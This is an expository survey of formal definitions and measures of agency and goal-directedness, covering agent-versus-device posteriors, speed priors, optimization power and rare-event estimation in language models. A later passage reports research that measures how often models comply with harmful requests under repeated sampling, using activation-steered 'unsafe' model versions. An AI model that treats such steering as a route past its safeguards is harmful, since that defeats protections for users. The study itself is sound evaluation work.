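At each time step the system receives an input and returns an output. A device is any rule that assigns probabilities to the next output, given all inputs and outputs so far. The device mixture averages over a class of devices:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x).

Here x and y are the full input and output sequences, and d(y | x) is the probability that device d assigns to y given x. The weight w_d is the prior plausibility of device d, and the weights sum to 1.

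An agent also assigns probabilities to outputs, but the observer derives them from a utility function u and a model of the environment. After each history, the observer works out which actions are best for u. The agent takes one of these with probability 1 − ε, choosing evenly if several tie, and some other action with probability ε. The agent mixture M_g averages over utility functions, with weights w_u, and over all error rates ε from 0 to 1. Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior probability, so Bayes' rule yields

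P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The rule for ties removes one of the trivial goals, indifference between all outcomes. If a system is indifferent, every action is among the best, so the definition predicts that it acts at random. Indifference is still compatible with every policy, but it now predicts any regular policy badly.

The formula considers only two explanations, so when both mixtures predict the behaviour badly, the posterior reflects only which one predicts it less badly. It is also a subjective probability, because it depends on the classes and weights that the observer starts with. McGregor and colleagues, one of whom worked on the 2018 paper, later stopped treating the two descriptions as competing hypotheses, arguing that both can explain the same behaviour of the same system. Biehl and Virgo also don't compare predictions, and instead check whether the system's dynamics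 are consistent with interpreting it as an agent. Dropping the comparison avoids the choice of weights, but then there is no probability for the agent description.

### The universal form and the interpreter

Orseau and colleagues let M_d range over all programs of a universal reference machine, so that it includes every computable device, and give a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). This is the Solomonoff prior, adapted to systems with inputs. If the system follows a program of ℓ bits, the mixture's total prediction loss exceeds that program's by at most ℓ bits, however long the record. They also suggest this prior for utility functions, which amounts to inverting AIXI, since the observer infers the rewards from which AIXI would derive its actions.

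No program can compute this posterior. Its denominator includes the device mixture, which a program can approximate only from below. Computing the agent mixture requires the exact set of best actions, and no program can always tell a tie from a very small difference in value.

Even with unlimited computing power, the universal form has the defect that it caps the odds in favour of "agent", whatever the system does. Suppose that a program can do the planning, as it can in a known, computable environment. Then some program of c bits, an interpreter, reads a utility function and outputs the actions of an agent that pursues it. The interpreter and the utility function together are a device. Every agent whose utility function has ℓ(u) bits therefore has an equivalent device of ℓ(u) + c bits, so M_d is at least 2^(−c) times M_g, and the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed 2^c to 1. If the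 interpreter has 10 bits, the posterior cannot rise above 0.999. On a reference machine with planning built in, so that the interpreter takes one bit, it cannot rise above two thirds.

A device description can likewise be translated into an agent description. For any device without randomness, a contrived utility function can reward exactly the outputs of the device's program, which makes the description longer by a fixed amount. This also limits the odds against "agent", apart from a factor that comes from the unknown error rate and grows in proportion to the length of the record. The reference machine therefore largely determines how far the evidence can move the odds for a deterministic system.

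### Charging for running time

As a remedy, Orseau and colleagues propose the speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002 and which gives less weight to slow programs. His later paper *The New AI* states the principle that the total probability of everything that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) analyses his version and proposes a variant in which a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to print its output contributes 2^(−ℓ)/t. Doubling the running time therefore halves the contribution, as does adding one bit to the program. In Schmidhuber's version the contribution is 2^(−2ℓ)/t, up to a constant factor, so adding one bit divides it by four.

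Under the speed prior, redescribing an agent as a device adds a penalty for the time its planning takes. An interpreter that tries all sequences of 20 moves in four directions takes at least 4^20 steps, which adds at least 40 bits. The penalty is small when planning is easy, so the speed prior separates agents from devices only to the extent that planning is slow. For example, on a grid of 400 cells, a program that updates the values of the four moves in each cell 40 times takes about 64,000 steps, which adds about 16 bits.

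It also creates a bias in favour of agents, because the observer penalises a device's running time but not the computation needed to work out an agent's best actions. Any slow device then looks like an agent with a contrived goal. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a utility function of ℓ(u) bits a weight of 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)). They offer this as an example and do not derive it.

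The following example uses invented sizes. A device has a 100-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps, and a utility function that rewards exactly the device's outputs has 120 bits. Another system pursues a genuine goal of 100 bits. The interpreter has 30 bits, and planning takes 2^40 steps. The table gives the total for each description in bits, with the correction applied to both goals.

| Description | Filan and colleagues' variant | Schmidhuber's version |
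|---|---|---|
| Slow device, as a device | 140 | 240 |
| Slow device, as an agent with a contrived goal | 240 | 240 |
| Genuine agent, as an agent | 200 | 200 |
| Genuine agent, as a device with an interpreter | 170 | 300 |

Without the correction, the contrived goal would total 120 bits under the variant and beat the device's 140. With it, the device beats both the contrived goal and the genuine one. Under the variant, a genuine goal wins only if the interpreter's length plus the logarithm of the planning time exceeds the length of the goal. Under Schmidhuber's version, the genuine goal wins easily, but the contrived goal ties with the device and would beat a slower device. The result depends on which speed prior the observer adopts, and neither prior gets both cases clearly right.

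The speed prior makes the device mixture computable. Filan and colleagues run programs in phases, and in phase i each program of ℓ ≤ i bits gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps. After k phases, the contributions to Schmidhuber's prior not yet found add up to at most 2^(−k), so the search can stop once this remainder is small enough. No such bound on the remainder exists for Kolmogorov complexity.

The computation is still very long. For Schmidhuber's version, the time grows exponentially with the length of the record. An irregular record of 25 moves in four directions takes 50 bits, and the guaranteed upper limit on the search is at least about 2^100 steps. For the variant, Filan and colleagues give only a doubly exponential bound.

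They also prove that no algorithm can approximate either prior in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the record's length. The proof follows the one for the Solomonoff prior, with fast programs in place of all programs. If a fast approximation existed, a fast program could use it to build a sequence that the prior mispredicts at every step. But both priors make only about log n errors on such a sequence of length n.

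When a fast program generated the record, Schmidhuber's version takes polynomial time and the variant takes exponential time. However, the variant has the stronger guarantee as a predictor. Filan and colleagues prove that it also predicts well on random sources whose probabilities a fast program can estimate, and they leave open whether Schmidhuber's version does. Prediction quality affects the posterior, because a device mixture that predicts poorly makes systems that are not agents look like agents.

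### The form that ran

For their experiments, Orseau and colleagues replaced all of this with two short lists. A triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. There are four possible goals, one for each balloon, each weighted one quarter. Reaching the chosen balloon earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The environment is an MDP whose state is the triangle's row and column, and solving it once for each goal gives the best moves from every cell.

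A device's next move depends on its last move and on the next cell in that direction. The cell may be a wall, empty or one of the four colours, so with four possible last moves there are 24 contexts. A deterministic device picks one of four moves in each context, which makes 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible rules.

The mixture avoids going through them. It lets the four moves in each context have any probabilities, weights all possible values equally, and integrates. If the triangle visits a context n times and takes the four moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times there, that context contributes the factor

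3! · n₁! · n₂! · n₃! · n₄! / (n + 3)!

and M_d is the product of these factors over all contexts.

The average over error rates also has a closed form. Suppose that k of the triangle's T moves were among the best for some goal. Under that goal, the probability of the record is 1/((T + 1) · C(T, k)) multiplied by one factor for each step, where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. The factor is 1 divided by the number of best moves at that step if the triangle took one of them, and 1 divided by the number of other moves if it did not.

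### A worked posterior

Suppose the triangle has just moved right and takes ten more steps right across open floor, towards a magenta balloon eleven cells away. At every step, right is the only best move for reaching magenta. The cell ahead is always empty and the previous move was always to the right, so all ten steps fall into a single device context.

The magenta goal gives 1/11, which becomes 0.0227 after multiplying by its weight of one quarter. The other three goals are negligible because each adds less than a thousandth of that amount, unless their balloons lie on the same line. The devices give 3! · 10!/13!, or 0.0035. The posterior probability of "agent" is therefore 0.0227/(0.0227 + 0.0035), or 0.87.

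Predicting one step at a time gives the same figures. The device mixture starts with no information about the context and gives the move right a probability of 1/4, then 2/5, 3/6, and so on up to 10/13. The agent mixture includes a factor of 1/4 once, for the choice of balloon, and then predicts a best move with probability 1/2, 2/3, and so on up to 10/11. The agent mixture learns faster because it has only one unknown error rate, while the device context has three unknown probabilities.

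The posterior of 0.87 comes more from this difference than from the simplicity of the goal. If a device had a fixed move for each context and a single error rate like an agent's, the devices would also give 1/4 times 1/11, and the posterior would be 0.5. That would also be reasonable, since "keep going right" is about as simple as "go to the magenta balloon".

Now suppose the balloon lies five columns to the right and six rows down, and the triangle takes five steps right and then five down. Right and down tie as best moves for the first five steps, so the agents' 0.0227 shrinks by a factor of 32 to 0.00071. The devices have one context with five moves right and one down, which has probability 3! · 5! · 1!/9!, or 0.0020, and another with four moves down, which has probability 3! · 4!/7!, or 0.029. The product is 0.000057, so the posterior probability of the agent description is about 0.93.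 The turn favours the agent description because nothing the device observes explains why the triangle turns there.

### Six trajectories

Orseau and colleagues report how well each mixture predicted six trajectories. In the table, cost is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the mixture assigns to the moves. A lower cost means a better prediction, and a mixture whose cost is lower by 1 assigns the moves about 2.7 times as much probability.

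| Trajectory | Device cost | Agent cost | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 suffice | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Along the walls, turning whenever one is ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Towards one balloon, then to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 (with switching) | 1.00 |
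| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The results for circling and for the direct route are as expected. On the roundabout route to the blue balloon, the triangle wastes 30 steps but still counts as an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and no simple reaction leads there. The odds that it is an agent are about 98,000 to 1, compared with about 940 to 1 for the direct route to the magenta balloon. The roundabout route scores higher because its record is longer and so provides more evidence. The posterior measures confidence that the system has a goal, not how well the system serves that goal.

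The experiment did not compare the device description of wall-following with a description of a system that wants to avoid walls, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the second description is tempting. It would probably have done badly anyway, because most moves avoid a wall and the goal would rule out few of them.

In the fifth trajectory, the triangle turns away from one balloon before reaching it and goes to another. An agent description with a constant goal predicts this badly, with a loss of 92.14, and would score worse than the device description. Orseau and colleagues added a switching prior, under which the goal may change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Changes become less likely as the record grows, and allowing for them when none occurs adds at most the logarithm of t + 1 to the loss. The closed form for error rates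 does not combine well with switching, so they used 50 fixed error rates instead. The mixture also tracks which goal the triangle is pursuing. Between steps 3 and 19, it ruled out the magenta balloon but did not single out any of the others. It identified the green balloon with certainty only after the triangle had passed the entrance of the middle corridor.

The random trajectory shows the effect of having only two explanations. Describing its 100 moves as tosses of a fair four-sided die takes 138.63 nats, which is shorter than the description under either mixture. Orseau and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is hard to explain as either an agent or a device, yet the posterior probability of "device" is 0.92. An observer has to look at the description lengths as well as the posterior to see that neither explanation does better than chance.

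### What the lists save

Without switching, the computing time, excluding the time to solve the MDPs, is proportional to the number of goals times the number of steps. With four goals, this takes little computation. If any set of cells on a ten-by-ten grid could be the target, there would be 2^100 goals, and the observer would have to solve an MDP for each or find some way to search among them. If any program could be a utility function, the sum would be uncomputable. Solving the MDPs also requires a map of the grid, so this form of the measure needs more than the record of behaviour.

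The devices take little computation for a different reason. Contexts are independent, and a context that the triangle never visits contributes a factor of 1, so only visited contexts need any work. A longer memory would therefore add little computation. But if the device reacted to its last ten moves, there would be about six million contexts, and the triangle would rarely visit the same one twice unless its path repeated itself. The device mixture would then learn almost nothing from an irregular path, and the verdict would be "agent" more often.

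Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds. Their own measure also compares two probabilities, the probability of obtaining the policy by optimising a randomly drawn reward function and the probability of drawing the policy itself at random. They draw policies in both ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. This removes the need to sum over a list of goals, but someone still has to choose the distribution of reward functions.

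### Single choices and accidental success

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They object that a definition based on compression fails in very simple settings. If a system makes one choice between two options, its policy already has a very short description, and referring to a goal cannot make that description shorter.

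For a single move left or right, with one goal on each side, both mixtures assign the move probability 1/2, so the posterior stays at 0.5. This is correct, because one such move is not evidence either way.

The objection has more force when the same choice recurs. Suppose that a mouse sees cheese ten times on the left and ten times on the right, and that the possible goals are to get it and to avoid it. Under the gridworld formulas, adapted to two moves, a mouse that always goes to the cheese has a posterior of 0.85, and one that always goes left has about 0.00003. The measure thus separates the two mice clearly, but the 0.85 again depends on how many unknown probabilities each mixture has. With one error rate for devices too, the cheese-seeker's posterior would be about two thirds, however many rounds the observer recorded. A policy that takes two bits to state leaves very little to compress,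 as Kenton and colleagues say. (Half of the agent mixture's score comes from a mouse that wants to avoid the cheese and makes the wrong move every time, since error rates run up to 1.)

Their other objection is that the definition considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake accidental success for agency. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The rock is a weak example against this definition because "it stays where it is" is already about as short as a description can be, and a description in terms of a goal could not be much shorter.

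The gridworld provides a stronger example. A triangle that mindlessly keeps moving right scores 0.87 after ten steps if a balloon happens to lie ahead, and would score 0.998 after a hundred. More computation on the same record would not correct the mistake. But if someone moves the balloon behind the triangle after ten steps and the triangle takes ten more steps to the right, the same formulas, with all four goals counted, reduce the posterior to less than one in ten thousand, provided that no other balloon lies straight ahead. The definition can therefore detect accidental success when the record includes a suitable change in the environment, but it does not require the record to include one.

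Researchers still disagree about systems that do well under every such change by following a fixed rule. Orseau and colleagues think AlphaGo's policy network is still naturally described in terms of goals, even though it is purely reactive. Kenton and colleagues hold that a trained policy is generally not an agent once training stops, because it will not adapt if the effects of its actions change. They count the training process as the agent.

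## Measures that need the distribution of possible outcomes

Orseau and colleagues judge a system by how well a goal predicts its moves, whereas optimization power evaluates only the outcome. It measures how improbable an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have been if nothing had aimed for it. The formula is a single logarithm, but it requires the probability distribution over all possible outcomes.

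### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes to measure how small a target a system hits within a larger space of possibilities. The measure has three inputs:

- a space of possible outcomes
- a measure on that space, which gives each outcome a weight
- a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes but does not say how much better one is than another

The optimization power of an outcome x, in bits, is

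OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the share of the total weight. If all outcomes weigh the same, P is the number of outcomes at least as good as x divided by the number of all outcomes.

For example, a system might control a panel of 20 switches and prefer to have more of them on. Suppose it leaves 18 on. Of the 1,048,576 possible settings, 190 have exactly 18 switches on, 20 have 19 on and one has all 20 on, so 211 do at least as well. That is about 1 in 4,970, which gives an optimization power of 12.3 bits.

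The number of bits is also roughly the logarithm of the number of random tries it would take to match the result. A program that tries a million random settings of a larger panel and keeps the best one therefore reaches about 20 bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure ignores the number of trials, so it does not distinguish a clever method from a lucky or patient one. An aimless system reaches k bits with a probability of at most 2^(−k), so at most about one in a thousand such systems will score 10 bits or more. Another commenter pointed out that a high score need not be evidence of an optimizer. If every optimizer that could be at work would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that none was.

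The preference ordering is an input, so the observer has to supply it. With an ordering contrived to rank the observed sequence highest, any sequence of 30 coin tosses would count as 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky rules this out by requiring that attributing preferences to a mind shorten the total description of what happens, a kind of comparison that Orseau and colleagues later formalised. This requirement brings back the difficulties of computing description lengths, unless the goal is known in advance, as it is for a chess program.

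### When counting is easy

The number of outcomes is a poor guide to how hard the calculation is. A panel of 300 switches has about 2 × 10^90 settings, far too many to list. But if the goal is to have as many switches on as possible and 270 are on, the number of settings that do at least as well is a sum of 31 binomial coefficients, which a computer adds up instantly. Dividing that sum by the total number of settings and taking the negative base-2 logarithm gives 162.8 bits.

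The formula works because only the number of switches matters. If each switch instead has a whole-number value from 1 to 100, and the system prefers a higher total, there is no such formula, but a program can still count the settings. It goes through the switches one at a time and keeps a table of how many settings give each total. The total is never above 30,000, so the program needs at most about nine million additions.

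Other preferences allow no such shortcut. Suppose that a setting is good if, in every pair on some list of pairs of switches, at least one switch is on. Turning on all 300 switches satisfies any such list, so a good setting is easy to find, but counting the good settings is hard. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that a fast method of counting them for every list would also give a fast method of solving every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Later results extend this to approximate counts. A count that is right to within a factor of two would give the optimization power to within one bit, but if the usual assumptions hold, no fast method can produce such a count for every list.

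Yudkowsky concedes that nobody will be able to calculate exact optimization power for most real problems. He compares the measure to Bayesian updating over all hypotheses, an ideal for judging cruder methods.

### What plain sampling costs

If there is no formula for the probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one, an observer can estimate it by drawing outcomes at random from the distribution and recording how often they are at least that good. If the true probability is p, N draws give about Np such outcomes, and the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np). An error of 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 such outcomes, or 100/p draws.

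| Optimization power | Probability p | Draws for a 10 per cent error |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 bits (18 of 20 switches) | 1 in 4,970 | 5 × 10^5 |
| 20 bits | 1 in 1.0 × 10^6 | 10^8 |
| 100 bits | 1 in 1.3 × 10^30 | 10^32 |
| 162.8 bits (270 of 300 switches) | 1 in 10^49 | 10^51 |

Each additional bit doubles the number of draws needed. At a billion draws per second, 100 bits would take about four million billion years. In the first row, sampling saves almost no work, since half a million draws is nearly half the number of all settings.

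A 10 per cent error in p changes the optimization power by only about 0.15 bits, which is more precision than anyone is likely to need. Tolerating a larger error helps little, because even an estimate good to within a bit or two requires at least a few hits, and the first hit alone takes about 1/p draws. Stronger optimization is therefore harder to measure by plain sampling, which has to reach an equally good outcome by chance.

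### Which distribution

All these figures depend on the weights given to the outcomes. If each switch has a spring that leaves it on nine times in ten, 18 or more of the 20 switches will be on with probability 0.68 without anyone's help, and the same result scores 0.6 bits instead of 12.3. The figures also depend on how the possibilities are divided into outcomes. If the outcome is just the number of switches that are on, there are 21 possible outcomes, and three of them are good enough. If all 21 have equal weight, the result scores 2.8 bits.

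*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) replaces counting with a default distribution, which represents what would happen if the system did not act or took some default action. Optimization power is then the negative logarithm of the probability, under this distribution, of an outcome at least as good as the one the system achieved. The default distribution determines how to weigh outcomes, but whoever applies the measure has to supply it. One commenter argues that finding it is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a distribution that reflects this already contains most of the information about difficulty that the measure was supposed to provide.

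Constructing the baseline can also be difficult because it requires removing the system's purpose from the model of the world while keeping everything else, which requires knowing where the purpose is. Suppose that a friend drives a visitor to the airport by streets the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but confidently expects to arrive. The natural baseline instead has the driver turn at random at each junction, which makes arrival very unlikely. The driver's purpose is easy to identify in this example. For a system that may or may not have a goal, identifying the purpose is close to the question that the measure should answer.

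### Properties that a better measure should have

A preference ordering doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that takes a utility function into account. They think reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst.

Their first attempt measures every utility from the worst outcome upwards and takes the fraction of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. It fails on the example that motivated it, because the worst of the three outcomes contributes nothing. The other two therefore always account for the whole expected utility, and the second best scores 0 bits in both cases. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel reject the formula for a different reason, its dependence on outcomes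 that cannot happen. By their definition, adding an impossible outcome with a terrible utility raises the score, although they write that it makes the score arbitrarily low. With four equally likely outcomes of utility 0, 1, 2 and 10, reaching the best gives 10/13 of the total, or 0.4 bits. Adding an impossible fifth outcome at −1,000 changes the fraction to 1,010/4,013 and raises the score to 2 bits, which is what the original measure gives.

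An earlier attempt fails differently, because its score depends on an arbitrary choice of zero for the utility function. Altair (2012), in *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, wanted constant positive power to mean exponentially growing expected utility, which suggests dividing the growth of expected utility by its size. A rise from 1 to 2 then scores 1, but if 100 is added to every utility, the same improvement scores about 0.01.

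MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel next listed the properties that a measure should have. Such a measure takes as inputs the default distribution, the distribution that results from the system's action, and a utility function.

1. Small changes in the inputs change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference.
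4. The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
5. An action with a higher expected utility scores higher.
6. Tossing a coin between two actions scores the average of their two scores.

They added an informal seventh, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the outcomes of an action, lacks the first, fourth and fifth. For example, with eight equally likely outcomes, a system that changes nothing averages 1.1 bits. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, an action that secures the middle one scores 0.58 bits. An action that tosses a coin between the worst and the best scores 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is lower.

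The impossibility result is that a measure with the first six properties can be little more than expected utility itself. The sixth property makes an action's score an average of scores attached to single outcomes, and the fifth makes these scores rank all gambles exactly as the utilities do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two scales which agree on all gambles can differ only in their unit and their zero. The fourth property fixes the zero at the default, so only the unit remains free. One measure with all six properties is the gain in expected utility divided by the gap between the best and the worst outcome. The six formal properties are therefore compatible with one another, but they conflict with the informal seventh. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call their result only moderately strong evidence because some ingenious choice of unit could still be interesting.

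Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, suggested avoiding this problem by giving up the sixth property. His measure is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution that would give at least as much expected utility as the action does. Effects of the action that are irrelevant to the goal therefore don't add to its score. The size of a change is the relative entropy between the default and changed distributions, which depends on their order. In the order that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use, any action that makes the best outcome certain scores infinity, unless that outcome was already certain. In the reverse order, it scores the same as in Yudkowsky's measure, which is 20 bits for turning on all 20 switches.

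None of this makes the measure easier to compute. Yudkowsky's measure requires one number from the default distribution, the probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. Measures based on expected utility require averages over the whole distribution, and Garrabrant's also requires a search for the smallest sufficient change.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, does not use the baseline and looks instead at how a system changes over time. An optimizing system is a physical process that tends towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much broader set of starting points, called the basin, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. Flint treats an optimizer and the thing it optimizes as one system. For a robot operating a switch panel, the test is whether the robot and panel together end up with the switches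 on.

The definition only says whether or not a system is optimizing, and applying it requires the system's behaviour from many starting points. A record of one run is not enough, though it supplies the outcome that Yudkowsky's measure uses. For the robot and its panel, an observer would set the switches at random, let the robot work, interfere now and then, and see where the panel ends up. This part takes relatively few trials, because an optimizing system usually reaches its target. If 300 random starts all lead to the target, the observer can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of starting points do.

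But sampling cannot show that every starting point leads to the target. A robot could fail from just one of 2^300 starting settings, and no realistic number of trials would be likely to find it. It is also not always clear how long to run each trial. A deterministic system of 300 switches can go through as many as 2^300 settings before it repeats, and for a program with unlimited memory, deciding whether it ever reaches the target is again the halting problem.

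Flint's definition also leaves open how much smaller the target set must be than the basin of attraction. One reader asked whether a target set that lacks only one of the basin's configurations would qualify, and suggested using the ratio of the two sets' sizes. For a robot that turns on all 20 switches from any setting, the ratio is 2^20 to 1, or 20 bits, which equals its optimization power if the outcome distribution gives every setting the same weight. Using the ratio therefore requires a measure on outcomes, which Flint's definition seemed to avoid.

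A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point meets the definition. *Defining optimization* calls such cases boring optimization, because people find optimization interesting for being surprising in some way. Excluding the marble would require a further condition, such as a penalty for systems with a simple mechanical description.

### Estimating rare events without waiting for them

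The sampling requirements in the table apply when an observer draws from the outcome distribution itself. Statisticians have long had better methods for rare events, such as importance sampling, which draws from another distribution under which the event is common and weights each hit to correct for the change. The weight is the outcome's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one.

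For the panel with 270 of 300 switches on, one can draw settings in which each switch is on with probability 0.9. More than half of these settings have at least 270 switches on, and each of those gets a tiny weight. The rest get a weight of zero, and the average weight over all draws is an unbiased estimate of the original probability. A 10 per cent error takes about 950 draws instead of 10^51. The method works so well here because it is obvious that the draws should favour switches being on.

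A second method, splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of common ones. To estimate a probability of 1 in a billion, one can start with a large random sample, keep the better half, produce varied copies of the survivors that also score above the halfway threshold, and repeat about 30 times. Each step only requires estimating a probability near one half. The hard part is producing copies that are representative of all outcomes above the current threshold.

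Wu and Hilton (2024) tried both methods on language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a random input makes a small model rank one particular token above all others. They used models with one, two and four layers, eight kinds of random input, and tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5) (17 to 30 bits). For reference values, they ran each model on 2^32 inputs (about four billion). They then limited each method to 2^16 model calls (about 65,000). Plain sampling with that many calls would almost always find nothing.

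Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that used the model's gradients to favor input tokens likely to trigger the output. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines the parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so n samples yield n² combinations. It doesn't require finding an input that triggers the output. Importance sampling performed best, but quadratic logit decomposition still beat a constant guess, the stand-in for plain sampling.

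Importance sampling is limited in principle because it has to find inputs that produce the outcome. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which nobody can reverse, no search will find an input that produces a given hash. Yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton therefore hope for methods that estimate probabilities by analyzing the model's internals.

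Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, revisited the same benchmark and found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton corrected these zeros using a fit to the reference values, which would be unavailable in a real application. Quadratic logit decomposition avoids zeros but overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to the activations. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, it performed better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one- and four-layer models and equally well on the two-layer model, but it performed worse when underestimates were penalized heavily. Some of the activations this method visits may not correspond to any possible input.

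The reference values are imprecise. At a probability of 10^(−9), four billion inputs give about four hits, and the relative standard error is 48 per cent, which matches the 1/√(Np) rule for N inputs and probability p.

### Larger models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to five models that people use, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, to estimate how often a model would comply with a given harmful request if asked repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of 313 requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74 per cent of them when it gave 10,000 random answers to each.

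To estimate these small probabilities, they built an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sampled answers from that version, and weighted them to correct for the change. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They could estimate a probability of about 10^(−4) from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would include no harmful ones 95% of the time. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10^(−12), but they checked the method against 10,000 plain samples, which is too few to confirm probabilities that small. The method requires access to the model's weights and a second model to judge the answers, and they tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

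Small probabilities can also be estimated by extrapolation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of a few hundred queries was to elicit a given behaviour, took the ten highest values, and used extreme value theory to predict the highest value among many more queries. The theory implies that the highest values, after a suitable transformation, are linear in the logarithm of the number of queries. They used 900 queries to predict the highest value among 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They tested the method only on Claude models, extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many queries, and assumed that later queries come from the same distribution as the first ones.

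For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one specific harmful text, which is easy to get from a language model in a single pass by multiplying token probabilities. They acknowledge that many other texts would do the same harm. Accounting for those texts is another form of the counting problem, because it requires summing the probabilities of all outcomes that are at least as good, which is hard to compute.

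### From rare outputs to optimization power

These methods estimate how often a given model produces a given behavior. Optimization power needs the probability that a default process, without the system's efforts, would do as well as the system did. Angell and colleagues sample from the model's own distribution and ask a judge for a yes or no on each sample. Measuring optimization power would instead require sampling from a baseline and comparing each result with the one the system achieved, using a ranking that covers every possible result. Wu and Hilton estimate the probability of a single token, while the outcome of a plan depends on a long series of actions and on how the world responds.

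The probability estimates might be precise enough. An error of a factor of ten changes the optimization power by 3.3 bits, which hardly matters when the total is 100 bits. An estimate of zero is much worse, because it makes the optimization power infinite. Methods that miss rare successes therefore make a system look like a stronger optimizer than it is.

One could adapt importance sampling by drawing from the system under study, which often reaches good outcomes, and weighting each success by how likely the baseline was to make the same moves. On the panel of 20 switches, this gives the wrong answer if the system always turns on the same 18. Every draw is then the same setting, which has a probability of 2^(−20) under the baseline. The estimate is 20 bits instead of 12.3 because the other 210 settings that do at least as well never appear. Angell and colleagues guard against such gaps by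 mixing the unsafe model with the original one. The mixture can in principle produce everything the original can, but finding the missing successes may still take a great many draws.

A language model also lacks an obvious baseline. Tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 almost never form a sentence, and an exact text of 100 tokens has a probability of about 2^(−1,561). Against this baseline, almost any fluent answer would score hundreds of bits, mostly for being grammatical. A model trained only to predict text is a more sensible baseline and would give the same answer a much lower score.

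## Definitions that need interventions on the environment

Optimization power compares what a system achieved with what would probably have happened without it. Kenton and colleagues instead consider whether the system would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Testing for such adaptation requires no baseline and no prior over programs, but the tester must be able to change how the world responds to the system and give the system a chance to learn about the change.

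### A mouse on ice

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse cannot see the cheese before moving.

Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. The advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so right is the better choice when p and q are both above one half or both below it. If q drops to 0.1, a mouse that knows about the change should go left. It should also go left if p drops to 0.25 and q stays at 0.9, because it then usually slips to the side it did not choose. If p drops only to 0.55, right is still the better choice, so an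 experimenter who makes the floor slightly more slippery will see no adaptation even in a perfectly rational mouse.

Kenton and colleagues distinguish object-level variables, which take a value in every round, from mechanism variables, which fix how the object-level variables depend on one another. The object-level variables here are the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has exactly one mechanism variable: the mouse's decision rule for its choice, the slip parameter p for its position, and the cheese parameter q for whether it gets the cheese.

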